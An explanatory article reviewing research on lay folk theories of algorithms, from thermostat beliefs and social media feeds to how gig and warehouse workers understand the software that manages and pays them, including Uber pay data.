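# Lay folk theories of AI: how they shape blame, trust and demands for regulation

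## What is a folk theory of AI, and how do researchers study one?

A folk theory of AI is an informal explanation that a person pieces together from experience and hearsay, and uses to predict and judge how an AI system behaves. Examples include the beliefs that a social media app buries posts with links in them and that a chatbot gets smarter with every conversation. Researchers in human-computer interaction, communication and psychology collect these explanations because people may act on them when they decide what to post, how much to rely on a system, or whom to blame when it causes harm. Gagrčin, Naab and Grub (2024), in *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy*, reviewed 169 works on how people understand the algorithms behind online media and found that the number published each year had risen strongly since 2018.

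Researchers in this field use "AI" loosely, as people do in ordinary speech. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) point out in *Method, Mind, and Morality* that on social media alone, "AI" can mean the feed that picks the posts, a fake account that writes them, or the topic under discussion.

### A theory of the thermostat

The classic study of a folk theory is about home heating rather than AI. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about how they set their thermostats and concluded that most of them probably held one of two theories or a mixture of the two.

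An ordinary home furnace of the time ran at a single speed. The thermostat switched it on when the room fell below the chosen temperature and off when the room reached it. People who describe it this way hold what Kempton calls the feedback theory. Others hold the valve theory, in which the dial controls how much heat comes out, as a tap controls water. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared the dial to a gas pedal. When he came home to a cold house, he might turn it up high to get a lot of hot air out fast, then turn it down. According to the feedback theory this is pointless, since the furnace produces heat no faster with the dial at 85 degrees than at 68.

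Bill was not unusual. Of the twelve people interviewed in detail, two gave the valve theory in full and at least three more gave part of it. Kempton also drew on a survey of 43 American students and a study of 38 Welsh houses, where 62% of the people interviewed expected a higher setting to warm a cold house faster. From these three sources, he estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the theory. None of the samples was national, so the range is best read as a sign that many people did.

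The valve theory is wrong about how the heating works, but it can still lead to decent decisions. It correctly implies that a higher setting burns more fuel, though the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. It also implies that people should turn the dial up in colder weather, which helps in houses where some rooms are draughty. Even Bill's trick makes some sense, because a person who comes in from the cold feels chilly while clothes, walls and furniture are still warming up, and hotter air helps in the meantime. The feedback theory is correct but can mislead people. One woman's husband, who held this theory, insisted that turning the heat down at night saved nothing, because the furnace would have to make up the difference in the morning.

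The main drawback of the valve theory is the effort it takes. In a companion study, *Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss*, Kempton put recording instruments into seven Michigan houses. In one of them, where a woman named Jonelle lived with her mother and three grandchildren, the setting ranged between 50 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit in a single week, so someone had to keep watching the temperature. The theory wastes fuel only if people forget to turn the dial back, and this family seems to have remembered. By a rough calculation, the house used more energy the following year, when a new head of household left the dial at one slightly higher setting all day. Kempton cautions that a couple of cases cannot prove that the theory caused the behaviour.

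The blog post *thermostats mental models and physics* (2013) describes a newer furnace with a gas valve that can vary the rate of burning, so the valve theory may be much less wrong for its owner. A belief can thus become more or less accurate because someone has replaced the machine, and software is replaced far more often than furnaces. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* followed the radiator settings in 47 flats for a year and found that about a quarter of households hardly touched the controls, so their theories made little difference to their heating.

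### Folk theories, mental models and misconceptions

Kempton chose "folk" because members of a group share these ideas and pick them up in everyday life, and "theory" because the ideas are abstract enough to apply to similar cases and support predictions. Researchers who study algorithms adopted the term without fully agreeing on its meaning. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) sets out four competing definitions. All four treat the knowledge as informal, but they differ on points such as whether a folk theory has to explain causes.

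A mental model is narrower than a folk theory. It is a person's inner picture of a system, used to predict what the system will do with a given input. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) likens a mental model to a functional blueprint and describes folk theories as broader and less mechanical, closer to guiding beliefs about the whole system. A folk theory can include ideas about the motives of the company behind the product, which a mental model usually leaves out. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) drops the concept of mental models partly because its participants did not interact directly with the recommendation software, so there was no way to test whether they could "run" a model of it.

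A misconception is a checkable belief about a system that turns out to be false. The thermostat example shows how the three terms are related. Bill's whole outlook on heating, including his "Calvinist" feeling that it was sinful to turn up the dial, is a folk theory. His picture of the thermostat as a lever that feeds more or less heat into the house is a mental model. The belief that his furnace runs harder at 85 than at 68 is a misconception if the furnace has only one speed.

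Many folk theories can't be graded that way. Nobody outside the company can check "the app wants to keep me scrolling" as one checks a furnace, and part of the claim is a judgment rather than a fact. DeVito and colleagues stress that a theory is good enough for the person who holds it if it helps them get what they want. How quickly people give up a bad theory depends a great deal on what they can see. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of semi-autonomous cars, points out that drivers watch the car's decisions as they happen and keep revising their ideas. Someone trying to work out why their post got few views has much less evidence.

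### What the systems do, and who sets their goals

A ranking system puts items such as search results or job applicants in order. A recommender system chooses and orders the posts, videos, songs or products that each user sees. The most familiar example is a social media feed. In a simplified version, the software gathers candidate posts and estimates how likely the user is to like, comment on, share or linger over each one. It multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the results for each post, and shows the posts with the highest totals first.

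A hypothetical example shows how people's decisions affect the ranking. Suppose a like has weight 1 and a comment has weight 10. Post A has a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Post B, which is more quarrelsome, has a 10% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and ranks first. If a manager then cuts the weight of a comment to 2, A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.2, so A ranks first. The software's estimates are the same, but the order changed because the manager changed how much a comment counts.

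Most of the big platforms rank posts by some mixture of likes, shares, comments, views and viewing time, and favor newer posts, according to *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026). The companies seldom publish the exact formula. Their staff also keep monitoring, tuning and rewriting the software after launch, so an accurate explanation of a feed may soon be out of date.

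Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, price, rate or discipline people's work. A ride-hailing app offers a driver a trip at a certain price, collects the passenger's rating afterwards, and may lock the driver out if their average falls below a threshold set by the company. When one firm builds a system (the developer) and another puts it into service (the deployer), both make choices like this. For example, a warehouse that buys scheduling software sets the targets, within the options the supplier built in. The user (the person who operates the system) and the workers being scheduled may have no say in these choices.

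### Training and use

Most current AI systems get their abilities in training. Engineers choose a body of data and a numerical target, such as accuracy in predicting the next word of a text or whether a person will click. A program then gradually adjusts the system's parameters, which may be billions of numbers, to reduce its errors. The system does learn without step-by-step instruction, in the sense that nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, and often nobody can identify them afterwards. Professionals also disagree about how to describe this. Anthis and colleagues studied 57 interviews with people who work in AI, together with millions of news articles and social media posts, and found ongoing competition between the view that experts design AI from the top down and the view that its abilities emerge from sheer scale.

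Use is a separate stage, in which the system applies its parameters to new input. In a typical chatbot the parameters stay fixed while people talk to it, although the chatbot can draw on earlier parts of the conversation and some products save notes about a user for next time. The company's staff may decide to keep the transcripts and train a later version on them.

A recommender feed updates its record of a user with every click, so what it shows can shift within minutes, and some companies also retrain their prediction models automatically and often on fresh data. "It is learning from me" therefore fairly describes many feeds, though it is misleading about most chatbots in mid-conversation. But even for feeds, people chose which behaviour to record and which target to train toward, and they can stop the retraining. The lay idea of self-learning combines the claim that a system keeps teaching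 itself in use with the claim that people don't decide what it learns. Whether each claim is true of a particular product depends on whether its parameters change in use and on who chose the data and the target.

### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

When a system does harm, people ask who is responsible, but "responsible" has several meanings. In an invented case, a letting agency buys software to screen would-be tenants. The software wrongly matches an applicant, Ana, with a woman of the same name who was once evicted, and gives her a low score. A clerk who could have checked the record turns her down.

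Causal responsibility covers everything that contributed to the outcome. Here that includes the mistaken match, the clerk's click, the agency's decision not to require a second look, and the developer's decision to match people by name. Blame is a moral judgment that someone is at fault. Ana may blame the clerk while the clerk blames the supplier, even if they agree on all the causes. Psychologists have tried to model how people move from judging cause to judging fault, notably in the Path Model of Blame. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or put it right. A court could order the agency to compensate Ana even if the court thought nobody there had behaved badly, since many legal systems make employers liable for their employees' mistakes.

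Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to a body with the power to respond. Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese (2021), in *Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context*, borrow a definition in which that body can "ask questions, pass judgement, and impose consequences". If a housing regulator summons the agency and the agency shows that its checks were reasonable, the agency has been accountable and may owe nothing. The software is clearly one of the causes, and some people may blame it as well. But it has no money to compensate Ana, and the regulator cannot fine it.

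### Four ways to find out what people believe

Researchers usually start with interviews. Of the 169 works that Gagrčin and colleagues reviewed, 42 relied on interviews, 25 used surveys and 10 used survey experiments. DeVito and colleagues interviewed 28 people about the platform each person posted on most. The interviewer listed on cards every factor that a person thought might affect who saw their posts, then asked the person to arrange the cards to show how the platform worked. This method brings out the details of a theory and where its parts came from, but it does not measure how common the theory is. The 28 people were between 19 and 25 years old and had answered flyers on and around one American university campus.

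Interviews can also create the theories they are meant to uncover. Under questioning, Bill worked out that his parents' furnace must regulate itself, but seven months later he told Kempton that the questions had forced him to come up with the idea and that he had since forgotten it. People also describe their habits as more regular than they are. Jonelle's first interview suggested that she followed a daily routine with the thermostat, but the instruments recorded no such pattern.

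With a good sample, true-or-false surveys can measure how common a belief is. In summer 2019, Zarouali and colleagues asked 2,106 Dutch adults, chosen to match the population, whether five statements about algorithms in the media were true or false. Two of the statements were that algorithms are completely independent of human influence and that they are always neutral. The correct answer to all five was "false", so a respondent who tends to agree with survey statements would appear to hold five misconceptions. Two others are also harder to mark as false now. The statement that algorithms will replace human workers in the media is a forecast, and whether algorithms match human reasoning depends on the system and the year.

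A survey's sample matters as much as its questions. For Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, researchers asked 5,154 US adults in July 2026 to judge twelve statements about AI. On average, respondents got 48% right, although 59% said they understood the basics. They came from an online panel that does not recruit at random, and the researchers reweighted the answers to resemble the country. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a smaller panel of 1,320 people recruited by random selection, which makes its results safer to generalise. The 48% is also hard to interpret because guessing on a two-way question gives 50% on average, so the score could come from people who have no idea or from people with firm views, half of them wrong.

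Surveys taken only once do not show cause, either. Zarouali and colleagues found more misconceptions among people who learned about algorithms from friends and family. Those friends and relatives may have been misinformed, or people who know little about technology may be more likely to ask them.

In a prediction task, people look at some of a system's output, guess what it will do next, and get a score against what it actually does. Popowski and colleagues, for example, had 1,250 people predict how 25 different feed algorithms would order pairs of posts. This tests a mental model directly, but researchers need to know the right answer. Because platforms keep their algorithms secret, researchers mostly have to build their own systems. The secrecy is also why only 15 of the works in the review by Gagrčin and colleagues checked people's beliefs against facts, while 102 recorded how people themselves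 saw things. A short online session is a poor substitute for months of using an app, and people can score well with a wrong explanation, as Bill would have on a test about fuel bills.

In a vignette experiment, people judge a short invented story whose details vary at random. Half the readers might learn that the letting agency's software rejected Ana by itself, and half that the clerk approved its recommendation. Everyone then rates how much blame each party deserves. Because readers are assigned a version at random, a clear difference between the two groups must come from the difference in the story, which makes this the best of the four methods for finding out what causes a judgment. Its weaknesses are that the readers have nothing at stake and that the story tells them how the system works. Outside the experiment, people rely on their own ideas about how AI works, perhaps formed years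 ago, and they may not believe the story's explanation. The experiment therefore shows how describing software as acting alone affects blame, but not whether people who already think of AI that way assign blame differently. Researchers can ask about that belief in the same questionnaire and compare the answers with the ratings, but this shows only a correlation.

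## What do users believe about the feeds that rank and recommend?

Much of the early research on feeds was about Facebook's News Feed, which picks and orders posts from a person's friends and the pages they follow. Many users did not know that it left anything out. For *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (2015), Eslami, Rickman and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, and found that 25 of them (62.5%) thought the feed showed them every post. The researchers chose people to roughly match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and income. But more than half studied or worked at the local university, and 40 people are too few for a national estimate.

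### Missing posts on Facebook

Interviewers asked participants whether a story would appear in their own feed if an imaginary friend, Sarah, posted it where all her friends could see it. The 25 said it would. If they had missed a friend's post, they thought it was because they had scrolled too fast or not visited often enough.

The researchers then opened FeedVis, a tool they had built for the study. It showed two columns, one with everything the participant's friends had posted over a week or less, and the other with only the posts that Facebook had put in the feed. Eleven of the people who had not known about the filter discovered that they had drawn wrong conclusions about friends whose posts it hid. Seven had thought that these friends didn't post. One had assumed that a friend with family troubles had closed her account. The paper's title comes from a participant who had never seen a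 certain friend post anything and had concluded that they weren't very close.

Many people were angry at first, but 21 of the 40 came to appreciate the filter during the session, since much of what it hid was birthday greetings and likes between other people. When invited to correct Facebook's choices, participants changed only 17% of the posts they reviewed. They were much less happy with how it sorted their friends, and moved 43% of them to a different category (rarely, sometimes or mostly shown).

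The 15 who already knew about the filter had mostly worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others, and seven had reasoned that Facebook had too much content for anyone to see it all. Everyone who opened the site more than 20 times a day knew. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group also knew, because Facebook tells managers how many people each post reaches. Length of membership made no noticeable difference, so seeing the feed's output was evidently not enough to reveal the filter. All 15 had also changed at least one feed setting, though people who know about a filter have more reason to look for its settings.

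Rader and Gray put a similar question to Facebook users in a 2015 survey, asking whether the News Feed showed them every post by their friends. According to *Facebook*, a marketing blog post by IntoTheMinds, 73% felt that some posts were hidden, but only 20% speculated that an algorithm was choosing. The 73% need not conflict with Eslami's 62.5%, because a person can notice missing posts without suspecting software. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* lists six groups of belief from the written answers, including that there was no selection and that posts were missing because friends chose who could see them. *Friend Network as Gatekeeper* (2020), a study of the Chinese app WeChat, reports that over 60% of Rader and Gray's respondents implied that the feed had made them miss friends' posts.

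Fewer users are probably now completely unaware that software shapes their feeds. The 18 middle-aged YouTube viewers interviewed for the 2020 study generally knew that software recommended videos to them, but had only a limited idea of how. The comparison is loose because the people in Illinois used a different platform.

### Ten theories of one feed, and a protest about another

Eslami's team asked people to think aloud about any patterns they noticed while exploring FeedVis. A second paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), catalogues ten folk theories from these sessions. According to the personal engagement theory, people see more from friends whose posts they like, open or comment on. One of the 40 participants said, "if you don't interact with people you won't see their posts". The popularity theory is that a post needs a certain number of likes or comments before it reaches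 many people. Someone with a format theory might think that a picture posted without a comment reaches fewer friends. Other participants believed that Facebook balanced different kinds of friends and content, and some thought the selection was random. The theories about engagement and popularity resemble the weighted scores that the big platforms use. Seeing a feed can't correct the randomness theory, because any feed is consistent with it.

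FeedVis included what its designers called "seams", visible hints about what the software was doing, and people who saw them then made plans based on their theories. This is good evidence that people can theorise when given such hints. It also means that some of the ten theories may have formed during the session, as Bill's did when Kempton questioned him about his parents' furnace.

In February 2016, BuzzFeed News wrongly reported that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one ordered by relevance, and users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. The protest let researchers study opinions they had not prompted. For *Algorithms ruin everything* (2017), DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz collected 102,827 English-language tweets from five days of the protest. They and their assistants sorted 10,050 by hand and trained a program on the results to sort the rest. In the hand-sorted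 set, 68% of tweets were negative and fewer than 1% were positive.

Only 23% of these tweets (2,321) contained a theory of what the algorithm would do, and the researchers called 69% of those theories abstract. These included predictions that an algorithm would do something unspecified ("Algorithms ruin everything"), destroy the chronological order, or turn Twitter into Facebook. The other 31% were operational, meaning that they named a criterion for choosing tweets. In about 12% of all the theories, the algorithm would favor popular tweets; in 11%, it would show users what Twitter wanted them to see; and in 8%, it would guess each user's interests.

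Tweets were limited to 140 characters at the time, so the missing detail may reflect the format as much as the users' ideas. The angry users were also describing a system that did not exist, so they had to get their expectations from somewhere else, and some clearly got them from Facebook. People who complained about losing something specific, such as live commentary on sports, were more likely than chance to have an operational theory. But this is a correlation within single tweets, so it doesn't show whether the theory shaped the complaint.

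### Five theories from Germany

The media researcher Leyla Dogruel (2021) asked about algorithms across the internet instead of in a single feed. Dogruel interviewed 30 German internet users in person, identified five folk theories, and wrote 19 statements to illustrate them. Another 331 people then responded to the statements. They came from a commercial panel, with quotas to match the German population in age, gender and education.

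The economic orientation theory is that algorithms work for the company's profit. Someone who holds it might assume that the hotel at the top of a booking site pays the highest commission. The personal interaction theory is that what people see depends on what they did before, so someone who looks at running shoes once should expect to see them for a week. The popularity theory is that whatever most people click on rises to the top. The categorization theory is that software sorts people into groups and gives each group the same things. A new father might think he gets nappy advertisements because a company has filed him under young parents. The algorithmic thinking theory is that algorithms do something like thinking. Someone who holds it might believe that a music app noticed he was sad and picked a song to comfort him.

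The survey indicated that four of the theories were widespread in the broader population. The exception was the algorithmic thinking theory. Dogruel suggests this is probably because it rests on wrong ideas about what algorithms can do. That can't fully explain the result, because many false beliefs about algorithms are popular, including several that Zarouali and colleagues measured among Dutch adults. Respondents also answered before fluent chatbots were in everyday use, so the result might well be different today.

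Surveys like this can only measure agreement with statements that a researcher has written. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, started from people's own words instead. They collected metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and Twitter from 3,375 people. With a second sample of 1,547, they used factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to go together, to combine the metaphors into a few underlying theories. They repeated the analysis with 1,597 more people. Their samples are far larger than those in the interview studies, but while we can learn from a metaphor what sort of thing people think a feed is, we learn little about which post they expect to see next.

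### A buddy or a machine

For *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify* (2020), Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues studied users in Costa Rica. They asked 30 people to open their accounts on a projected screen and explain why Spotify had recommended each item. Another 22 people, in four focus groups, drew pictures of how they thought Spotify worked.

Many users drew Spotify with eyes, hands, legs and a smiling face. They thought of it as a social being that watches its listeners to find them good music, and some called it "my little buddy". They understood it through local ideas about friendship, which made the surveillance seem much less sinister. Others saw Spotify as a machine full of resources that would give them personal service if they trained it properly. Some people held both theories. When a recommendation is bad, people who see Spotify as a buddy will feel that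 it has misjudged a friend, while those who see it as a machine they train may feel partly at fault.

Siles and colleagues also noticed that people apply their theories about one app to another. Juliana, a 45-year-old doctoral student, assumed that Spotify kept offering her the same things because Netflix did. All the participants described themselves as heavy users and most had been to university, so casual listeners may have no such theories.

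The sense of personal contact extends beyond music. The introduction to *Living With Algorithms In Costa Rica* (Institute of Network Cultures, 2025), an interview with Siles about his research on several platforms, describes users who feel that Netflix is speaking directly to them and that TikTok is there to cheer them up. That sounds close to the algorithmic thinking theory, which found little support in Germany. The difference may be due to the country or the year, but people can also talk about a platform as if it were a person without believing that it is one. A drawing or a turn of phrase is weaker evidence of belief than a considered answer to a survey.

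The idea that users can train a feed is still common among young adults in the United States and elsewhere, although some have found that their control is limited. Participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young social media users, thought that feeds relied mainly on engagement. Two participants believed that their own clicks controlled the feed, but they felt differently about the results. One of the most satisfied said, "I and I alone curate my own feed and content". The other had liked a post about a conspiracy theory and then received many similar posts they did not want.

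### Feeds that filter people

Some TikTok users think the feed also discriminates between kinds of people. Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, interviewed 15 American users about the For You page, TikTok's main feed. Participants believed that it suppressed videos connected with some social identities, a belief later researchers call the strainer theory.

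Fifteen interviews can show that people believe this and how they reason about it, but not whether TikTok does it. Creators can see how many views a video got, but to know that the feed had suppressed it, they would also need to know how many views it would have got if someone else had posted it. Suspicions about hidden censorship have still spread far beyond TikTok, and several legislatures have passed or considered laws in response.

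Later studies suggest that users see the feed as more than a simple filter. *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?*, a 2025 study of Black femme creators on TikTok, adds to the strainer theory the complaint that the platform fits creators into stereotyped roles. If that is right, a video may get through because it matches a stereotype, which harms creators in a different way from being invisible. *We're not all construction workers* (2024) reports interviews with 19 Latinx TikTok users and a survey of 59. These users had trained their feeds, to some extent, to reflect their identity positively, but stereotypes and violent videos kept appearing.

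### How a hunch becomes common knowledge

A user's theory often begins with one odd experience. Bucher (2016) collected stories about the Facebook algorithm from 25 ordinary users. One of them, Jessa, had just moved to New York and was sleeping on a leaking air mattress. Her boyfriend looked at mattresses on Amazon, and one morning a mattress advertisement appeared in her Facebook feed. A coincidence like this can make a user wonder how the two events are connected. Bucher uses the term "algorithmic imaginary" for the ways people imagine and experience algorithms, and for what this leads them to do.

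Some people run small trials. After the FeedVis study, four of the participants began experimenting with their settings, and one compared notes with friends. But trials on a feed are hard to do well. If a woman's 6 p.m. video does better than her noon video, the hour may have helped, the second video may have been funnier, or the company may have changed something that afternoon. She can't tell which, because she has only one account and can't show the same people the same video for the first time at both hours.

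Content creators share and discuss their experiences with algorithms to improve their strategies together, a practice called "algorithmic gossip". Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, cite research in which TikTok users assumed that the posting time and the number of hashtags affected a video's reach. Gossip gives creators more cases to reason from, but it probably also favours tricks that seemed to work, since creators whose posts flopped have less to tell. It can also go out of date unnoticed when companies change their software. DeVito (2021) treats folk theories as something people build socially and have to adapt when a platform changes.

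Fan clubs are the most organised example of users acting on theories about feeds. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, followed 43 leading fans from 12 Chinese clubs between 2021 and 2023. These fans run clubs for Chinese and Korean pop singers, each with more than 100,000 followers. They develop ideas about what lifts a singer in a platform's rankings, test and refine them, and persuade ordinary members to act on them. The members like, comment, repost, push hashtags, and play songs repeatedly with the sound off. They have little say in the strategy, so most of them probably take the theory on trust.

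Fan clubs can test their ideas much better than Jessa can, because thousands of people can do the same thing to the same song on the same day and see the result on a public chart. Two companies have in effect confirmed that some of the tactics worked. In December 2020 Weibo, one of China's largest social media platforms, moved entertainment topics to a separate trending list after fans had repeatedly pushed their idols up the main one. In 2023 the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays, which implies that they had counted before.

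### Acting on a theory

When Eslami's team wrote to their participants two to six months after the sessions, 30 of the 40 replied, and 25 said they had changed how they used Facebook. Thirteen had started to use the News Feed settings. Ten had changed how they interacted with friends to change what they saw. The theory that likes affect the feed led some of them to give fewer likes, because each one would have consequences, and others to give more, to keep seeing a friend's posts. A few began to like their own posts in the hope of reaching more people.

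People on newer platforms do this more deliberately. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 users of apps such as Xiaohongshu, a Chinese site for sharing posts and videos, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Designers of recommender systems usually treat clicks and skips as implicit feedback, meaning signs of what someone likes that come from ordinary viewing. These users clicked and skipped to instruct the feed. They might click on a post only to get more like it, or quickly skip videos they normally enjoy because the feed had become repetitive. The software can't easily distinguish these tactics from a real change of taste, so they can make its predictions worse.

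Other tactics are meant to affect what strangers see. The TikTok users in *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* followed people and shared their videos partly to counteract suspected suppression. Some users write in "algospeak", replacing words they think moderation software will catch. In 2018, activists got large numbers of people to upvote Reddit posts about Donald Trump until Google's rankings connected his picture with the word "idiot".

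Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) point out that people's behaviour affects what an algorithm produces, and what it produces affects how they think about it. A person who believes that a feed rewards anger, and so posts angrily, adds to the angry posts from which it chooses. But the evidence that theories cause behaviour is weaker than these examples suggest. Most of it is people's own explanations of why they did something. The FeedVis study compared people before and after, with no control group, and none of these studies gave a theory to a random half of the participants to see how they would act on it.

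### What people think the company wants

People can have a theory of how a feed works without a theory of why it works that way. In the Twitter protest, only 126 of the hand-sorted tweets explicitly complained that the company was after money. Of the tweets that contained both this complaint and a theory, about two-thirds said Twitter would show users what it wanted them to see. Suspicion of the profit motive seems easier to find when researchers ask about it, as the support for Dogruel's economic orientation theory suggests. Some of the middle-aged YouTube viewers also thought company policy influenced their recommendations, along with their own actions, other users and the algorithm.

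Users are right that money matters. Social media companies tune their feeds for outcomes such as session length, engagement and return visits, according to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. Which of these matters most depends on how a company sells advertising. A company that charges by the number of people who see an advertisement has reason to keep users on the site for longer, while one that charges by the click may care more about how much they interact.

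Other people attribute the motive to the algorithm itself. YouTube creators in one earlier study described it as an agent who finds them work, a gatekeeper they have to bribe, or a drug dealer who keeps viewers hooked. Costa Rican listeners who drew Spotify with a smile gave it good intentions. These accounts leave out the managers who chose the algorithm's targets. *Strategic Knowledge*, an essay from the American research institute Data & Society, makes the same criticism of teenagers on TikTok. They debate which incentives are built into the feed, but their shared guesswork leaves out critical questions about the people behind it, and they may not realise how much those people's choices affect the results.

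When people do think of the company, what they accuse it of depends on the motive they see. Suppose a group's videos really do get fewer views on TikTok. Someone at the company may have ordered this, in which case the accusation is deliberate discrimination. Or the software may rank videos by engagement, and viewers may engage less with that group's videos. The accusation is then that managers chose to rank by engagement and did not check, or did not mind, what followed. Users can't tell from their phones which of these happened.

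Even people who agree on the motive don't all object to it. One of Eslami's participants felt like a mouse in Facebook's experiment but accepted that in exchange for a free service. The participant who had believed before the study that she was missing a friend's posts because they weren't close had stopped using Facebook when the researchers wrote to her months later. She felt that the company had lied to her, because it had neither shown her everything nor told her what it was doing.

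## What do workers believe about the algorithms that manage them?

Workers managed by algorithms use their theories about the system to decide which jobs to accept, how fast to work and whether to quit. A wrong theory can therefore cost them money, whereas a wrong theory about a social media feed might only lose someone a few views. Workers also get more evidence than most feed users because they can learn from every offer, payment and penalty, but the firm decides how much of the calculation they see.

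### What the software decides

Uber's software offers each trip to a driver at a set price, and the driver can accept or decline. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How Uber drivers revolt against algorithmic management*, drivers risk losing their accounts if their average passenger rating over their last 500 trips falls below around 4.5 to 4.6 stars. This is hardest on new drivers. Five four-star ratings in a driver's first eight trips bring the average below 4.4 even if the other three passengers give five stars, but would barely affect the average of someone with 500 trips.

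Uber used to charge passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%. It introduced "dynamic" pricing in London in early 2023 and in the rest of the UK by that summer. As Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately. Both depend on location, time, the chance that someone will cancel, and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Drivers see their own pay but not the fare, and Uber forbids them to ask passengers about it. Since about the end of 2024, the app has shown them Uber's average share for the week, but not its share of each trip.

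In delivery work, software picks the courier for each order and calculates pay and bonuses. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 Indian gig workers and 21 platform executives, business leaders and worker advocates. They report that platforms judge workers by their log-in times, customer ratings, complaints, travel efficiency and the share of orders they accept. Some platforms also check selfies to confirm the right person is working and in uniform. One worker sent a selfie in the company T-shirt and still received a penalty for not wearing it. Some apps show earnings in real time, but workers often can't tell why they got an order or why their pay changed.

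Amazon's warehouses use software to direct people who have ordinary jobs and human managers. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of research in workers' online communities and interviews with 16 workers from 12 US states. Pickers, who fetch items, carry a scanner that shows what to fetch next. The software times the gap between scans and calculates a "rate" in items per hour. Workers online described a standard of about 200 for new pickers and 420 in peak season. After a few minutes without a scan, the system records "time off task", and one interviewee said more than two hours of it meant instant dismissal. Workers can see their rate on a screen all day, but some had to find out for themselves how the system calculated it.

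### Favoured newcomers, punished refusals and personal prices

Many gig workers believe that platforms favor new recruits. During Kumar and Narayanan's fieldwork in Delhi, couriers for a fast grocery service went on strike because, they said, the company had cut their pay while new hires earned more for the same work. Another interviewee confirmed that platforms often hear this complaint. Platforms lose workers quickly, so they have an obvious reason to pay new recruits well in their first weeks, but the researchers had no pay records to check whether they did.

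The second common belief is that workers are punished for refusing jobs. An Uber driver in the study by Binns and colleagues described rejecting two trips and then getting no offers: "Is the system trying to ignore me?" The driver felt pushed to accept the next one whether it suited or not. In India this belief has some support, since platforms measure acceptance rates, but that doesn't show that two refusals stop the offers for the next half hour, when there may just have been little demand.

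Möhlmann, Alves de Lima Salge and Marabelli (2023) studied how Uber workers arrive at such ideas. *Algorithm Sensemaking* builds on the work of the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who argued that people act first and then interpret a situation that their own actions have partly created. The paper divides this process into focused enactment, selection modes and retention sources. Roughly, workers act and notice what follows, choose an explanation, and keep it for later use. The Uber driver declined two trips, noticed the silence and decided it was punishment. A driver who keeps this explanation and accepts every trip from then on will never find out whether refusals mattered. Möhlmann and colleagues argue that this process connects the tensions workers feel in their jobs to what they do about them. Their theory comes from a single case study, and they did not measure the strength of that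 connection.

The third belief is that the software sets a different price for each person. Uber's chief executive gave drivers some reason to think so when he told investors in 2024 that the company's focus was on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. He was describing where the company was heading. To show that two drivers get different pay for the same trip, researchers would need to compare offers made to both at the same moment, and each driver sees only their own.

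Workers also suspect that the software holds them back just before they earn a bonus. One of Kumar and Narayanan's interviewees said that order allocation slowed as workers approached the bonus threshold. This suspicion is especially hard to check from one worker's orders alone, because people notice the wait for the last order before a bonus more than earlier waits.

### What 1.5 million Uber trips show

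Binns and colleagues compared drivers' suspicions with company records. UK law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, collected the records of 258 UK drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. A few months after the new pricing arrived, the researchers showed 15 drivers some early graphs and asked them what to investigate, so the drivers stated several of their theories before the main analysis.

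The researchers calculated hourly pay in two ways. The first follows a UK employment tribunal, whose view the Supreme Court upheld in 2021, and counts all the time a driver is logged in and available. The second follows Uber and counts only the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger.

| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
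| Hourly pay, leaving out waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's surplus per driver-hour | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after it. They are adjusted for inflation, but drivers must still cover fuel, insurance and maintenance from them. The surplus is what remains of the fares after Uber pays the driver, per hour of work on trips. Uber has other costs, so this isn't profit. The surplus figures cover different periods, January 2020 to February 2022 and March 2023 to October 2024, because the fare data for the year in between were unusable.

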